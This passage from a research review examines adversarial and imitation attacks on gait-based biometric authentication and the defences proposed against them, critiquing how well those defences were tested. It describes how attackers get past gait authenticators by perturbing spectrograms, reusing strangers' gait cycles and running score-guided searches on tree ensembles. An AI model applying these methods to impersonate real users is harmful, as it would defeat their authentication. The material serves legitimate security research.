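In 2026, Yang and Yang, in *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, tested transfer attacks on seven undefended networks. The attacker computes a change on one network and hopes that another will name a chosen person. At each step the method uses the gradient for the whole image and for crops of its most informative regions, so that the change disturbs features that different networks share. There were two datasets, one of walking and one of several activities, each with six people:

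| Data | Average accuracy without attack | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 97.7% | 35.5% |
| Several activities | 97.9% | 32.1% |
| Walking, split by recording order | 79.0% | 46.8% |

The best older method had a success rate of 28.5% on the walking data. With six people, an attack that caused a random error every time would hit its target 20% of the time, so a success rate of 35.5% is better than chance but still limited. Radar noise offered little protection, as the success rate was still 32.5% at the highest noise level tested.

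The last row of the table shows that the networks became much less accurate and easier to attack when Yang and Yang divided their recordings chronologically. The original split may have put very similar recordings in both the training and the test data. A defence tested on such a split, in this or any other study, could look better than it would in use.

The attack alters the finished spectrogram, so the attacker must already have access to the radar's software. Producing the same altered spectrogram by walking differently or transmitting a false signal would be harder.

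### Borrowing another person's steps

An attacker may not need to compute a perturbation if someone else walks like the victim. Many gait authenticators split a recording into gait cycles and classify each one separately. Zhu and colleagues clustered other people's cycles by similarity of walk and used the clusters to choose which cycles to submit, much as the K-means++ attack does with typing.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on six kinds of authenticator, using public data from 744 people. Five of the six had equal error rates below 10%. Within 50 tries, the attack got past the authenticators of 57% to 100% of users, depending on the model, and it did better than choosing gait cycles at random. They also had 20 volunteers imitate one another's walks. With those recordings, the attack succeeded within ten tries for 35% to 100% of users, compared with 15% to 60% without imitation.

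Zhu and colleagues' defence is a recurrent network that splits the signal into frequency bands and reads three consecutive gait cycles. It trains on ordinary walks, with no attack samples. They then redesigned the attack for this defence, submitting either one cycle from a stranger repeated three times or three consecutive cycles from the same stranger. Within 50 tries, the second version got past the defence for 5% of users in the public collection, 10% in the smaller one and 15% when the attacker had imitations.

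This is a fair test against attacks that use other people's walks, because Zhu and colleagues adapted the attack to the defended model. But part of the gain may come from the network becoming stricter, since reading more gait cycles also made it reject genuine users more often. The researchers did not try a gradient attack, which is possible because the network is differentiable.

Later papers also study imitation attacks. *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (2023) collects gait patterns from nine people walking in various ways, and the attacker searches them for a match to the target. *SyncGait* (2025) lets a delivery drone recognise its customer by gait. Its tests include mimicry attacks and relay attacks, in which a malicious drone passes signals between the customer and the real drone.

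### Why trees have no gradient to hide

Some gait authenticators use ensembles of decision trees, which can work well with few samples per person. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether the average acceleration exceeds some value, and ends at a fixed number. Gradient boosting adds these numbers into a score, while a random forest combines the trees' predictions.

Suppose an ensemble has two trees and accepts any score above 0. The first tree adds 0.6 if feature *a* is above 0.3 and subtracts 0.4 otherwise. The second adds 0.5 if feature *b* is above 1.0 and subtracts 0.3 otherwise. An impostor with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6 scores −0.7. Raising either feature by 0.01 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and gives FGSM no direction to follow. Raising *a* by 0.25 crosses the first tree's threshold, which lifts the score to 0.3, and the system accepts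 the impostor.

Defensive distillation in its usual form doesn't suit a tree-based model, because it requires a neural network trained at a high softmax temperature, and trees have no useful gradient to hide. A designer could fit trees to another model's soft labels, but this wouldn't hinder an attacker who tries larger steps and watches the score.

Farinetti (2018) used this kind of search in a master's thesis from Turin, *Evasion attacks against machine learning-based behavioral authentication*. The data came from 17 people who wore sensors at nine body positions. Software reduced each stretch of about 2.5 seconds to 224 features, and each person had a separate gradient-boosted ensemble for each position. Equal error rates were 4% to 10%.

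The attacker could submit feature vectors and read the resulting score. In each round, the search tried changing every feature by a fixed step and kept the change that raised the score most. When no change helped, it reversed the step or made it larger. Farinetti started either from the attacker's own walk, recorded at the right body position, or from the victim's walk, recorded at a different one:

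| Largest step allowed, in standard deviations | Success from attacker's own walk | Success from victim's walk, other position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 44% |
| 1 | 67% | 68% |
| 2 | 84% | 91% |

A single round of the search would take at least 224 queries with all 224 features, so a server that counted failed attempts could detect it. Farinetti used fewer features, which shortens the search.

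The attack also changes each feature independently, which can produce impossible combinations because some features depend on others. A signal's energy, for example, follows from its mean and standard deviation. An attacker can submit such combinations only because the system computes features on the user's device and not on the server.

### Checks placed around the trees

Farinetti tested a defence in which a separate detector screens each input before it reaches the authenticator. The detector is a one-class SVM, trained only on real walking data from all users, and it rejects inputs that don't look like walking. It also rejected 4% to 6% of real walks.

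The detector rejected 10% to 40% of the samples that started from the attacker's own walk, and a larger share when the steps were large. If it rejects about 10% at a step of 1 and 40% at a step of 2, the attacker's overall success rate is about 60% and 50% respectively. Large steps are then no longer the best choice, but the attack still works more often than not with the smaller step. The detector rejected around 80% of the samples made from the victim's walk recorded at another sensor position, because they kept traces of that position.

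Farinetti computed all these samples against the authenticator alone, so even 40% may overstate how well the detector works. An adaptive attacker would include the detector in the search, keeping only changes that raise the authenticator's score without making the input look less like walking. Farinetti mentions adversarial training only as future work. A designer could apply it to a tree ensemble by running the search, labelling the results "impostor", refitting the ensemble and repeating.

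Verma, Moghaddam and Anwar (2021), in *Data-driven behavioural biometrics for continuous and adaptive user verification*, protected random forests with a confidence threshold. Their forests identified 51 people from phone and watch sensors during 18 activities, including walking. The attack, zeroth-order optimisation, estimates a gradient from the model's outputs:

∂f/∂x_j ≈ (f(*x* + *h*e_j) − f(*x* − *h*e_j)) / 2*h*

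Here e_j changes only feature *j*, and *h* is the size of the trial step. In the two-tree example, *h* = 0.01 gives zero for feature *a*, but *h* = 0.25 gives (0.3 + 0.7)/0.5 = 2, which is enough to guide the attack. The attack lowered the forests' accuracy from 97.6% to 28%.

Verma and colleagues noticed that the forests assigned low confidence to their wrong answers. For walking, average confidence was 0.65 on ordinary samples and 0.22 on attacked ones. They therefore set a confidence threshold for each activity, below which the system requires a one-time code instead. Only 2 of 457 attacked samples from the phone's accelerometer were misidentified with enough confidence to pass, as were 8 of 1,033 when the forests used all the sensors.

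Verma and colleagues describe the system as immune to adversarial attacks, but they attacked the forests without the threshold, so the attack didn't need high confidence to succeed. With 51 people, the wrong person can get the most votes with only a small share of the total, and an attack that stops there will fall below almost any threshold. Carlini and Wagner's parameter κ pushes an attack beyond that point, but Verma and colleagues report no attack designed to exceed the threshold. They also don't report how many genuine samples the thresholds reject.

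The threshold looks weaker for verification, where a separate forest distinguishes the genuine user from everyone else. These forests' wrong answers had a confidence of 0.50 to 0.75. The lowest possible confidence is 0.50, because with only two classes the winning one always has at least half the votes.

### Training on attack samples

A simple form of training on attack samples worked well in a study by Van hamme, Preuveneers and Joosen (2017), summarised by Farinetti. Their authenticator used gradient-boosted trees and two accelerometers on different parts of the body. The attack combined stolen readings from one of the victim's sensors with the attacker's own readings for the other, and raised the equal error rate from 3.7% to 17%. Adding such mixed samples to the training data lowered it to 4%.

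The training and test attacks were of the same kind, and neither used the model, so they did not need to be recomputed after retraining. The labelling is also easy, because half of every attack sample comes from someone else. But the attacker submitted an ordinary recording of their own walk. An adaptive attacker could choose the recording that best matched the stolen one, or alter it with a search like Farinetti's.

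Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues came closer to adversarial training in *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026), work they first presented in 2023. Their data came from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and software turned the recordings into moving skeletons with 13 joints. A convolutional network identified nine people from three-frame segments.

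The researchers began with a GAN that generates ordinary skeletons of each person. They then retrained a copy of its generator to lower

1 · A + 2 · D

where A is the classifier's accuracy on the generated skeletons and D is their distance from those of the original generator. The result is a supply of plausible skeletons that the classifier tends to get wrong, including many that are not small changes to a real recording. Zalameda and colleagues added them to the training data and trained the classifier again.

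They tested it with five other attacks on real skeletons. BIM and MI-FGSM are multi-step versions of FGSM, the second with momentum. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a classifier that had previously trained only on real data and for one that had also trained on ordinary synthetic skeletons:

| Test | Real data only | Real and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | +4.9 | +0.5 |
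| FGSM | +7.1 | +5.4 |
| PGD | +8.3 | +6.1 |
| MI-FGSM | +6.7 | +5.0 |
| BIM | +13.5 | +11.0 |
| Random noise | +24.0 | +1.0 |

The right-hand column is more informative because, in the left-hand one, the classifier also became more accurate without an attack, which could explain much of the gain under FGSM and PGD. The synthetic skeletons alone seem to have given most of the protection against noise, since adding the attack samples to them gained only one more point. Under gradient attacks, the attack samples added 5 to 11 points, with no loss of clean accuracy.

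Zalameda and colleagues say they repeated the attack procedure for the retrained classifiers, so the attacks appear to have targeted the defended models. They did not train a new attack generator against those models, and the original generator was trained only against the undefended classifier. Like Qin and colleagues in their mouse experiment, they did only one round of retraining. For the multi-step attacks they report only the improvement, so a classifier that gained 6 points under PGD may still fail most of the time.

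The classifier was also weak. Its best version identified only 72.7% of unaltered segments, with just nine people to choose from. Neighbouring segments of the same recording may have been in both the training and test data, and Yang and Yang's radar results suggest that accuracy could be even lower without this overlap.

The multi-step attacks used a budget of 8/255, borrowed from image research, on joint coordinates that run from −1 to 1. If that range covers two metres, an attack can move each coordinate by up to about 3 centimetres. Moving joints independently can make a shin longer in one frame than in the next, so a test with realistic skeletons should keep bone lengths fixed.

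### Evidence from activity recognition

Activity recognition, a related task, uses the same sensors to determine what a person is doing rather than who they are. Sah and Ghasemzadeh studied whether attacks on such systems carry over between models, people, sensor positions and datasets in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020). They point out that random noise causes far fewer errors than an adversarial perturbation, even when the noise is much larger.

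*WearGuard* proposes a defence for activity recognition with worn sensors. *SecureSense* (2022) covers activity recognition and authentication, using wireless signals instead of a device on the body. It trains the model to make similar predictions for attacked and original samples, as TRADES does, and reports significantly better accuracy.

A defence's success in activity recognition is weak evidence that it will work for authentication. An activity recogniser should assign the same label to everyone who is climbing stairs, so it can ignore the small personal differences in movement that an authenticator depends on.
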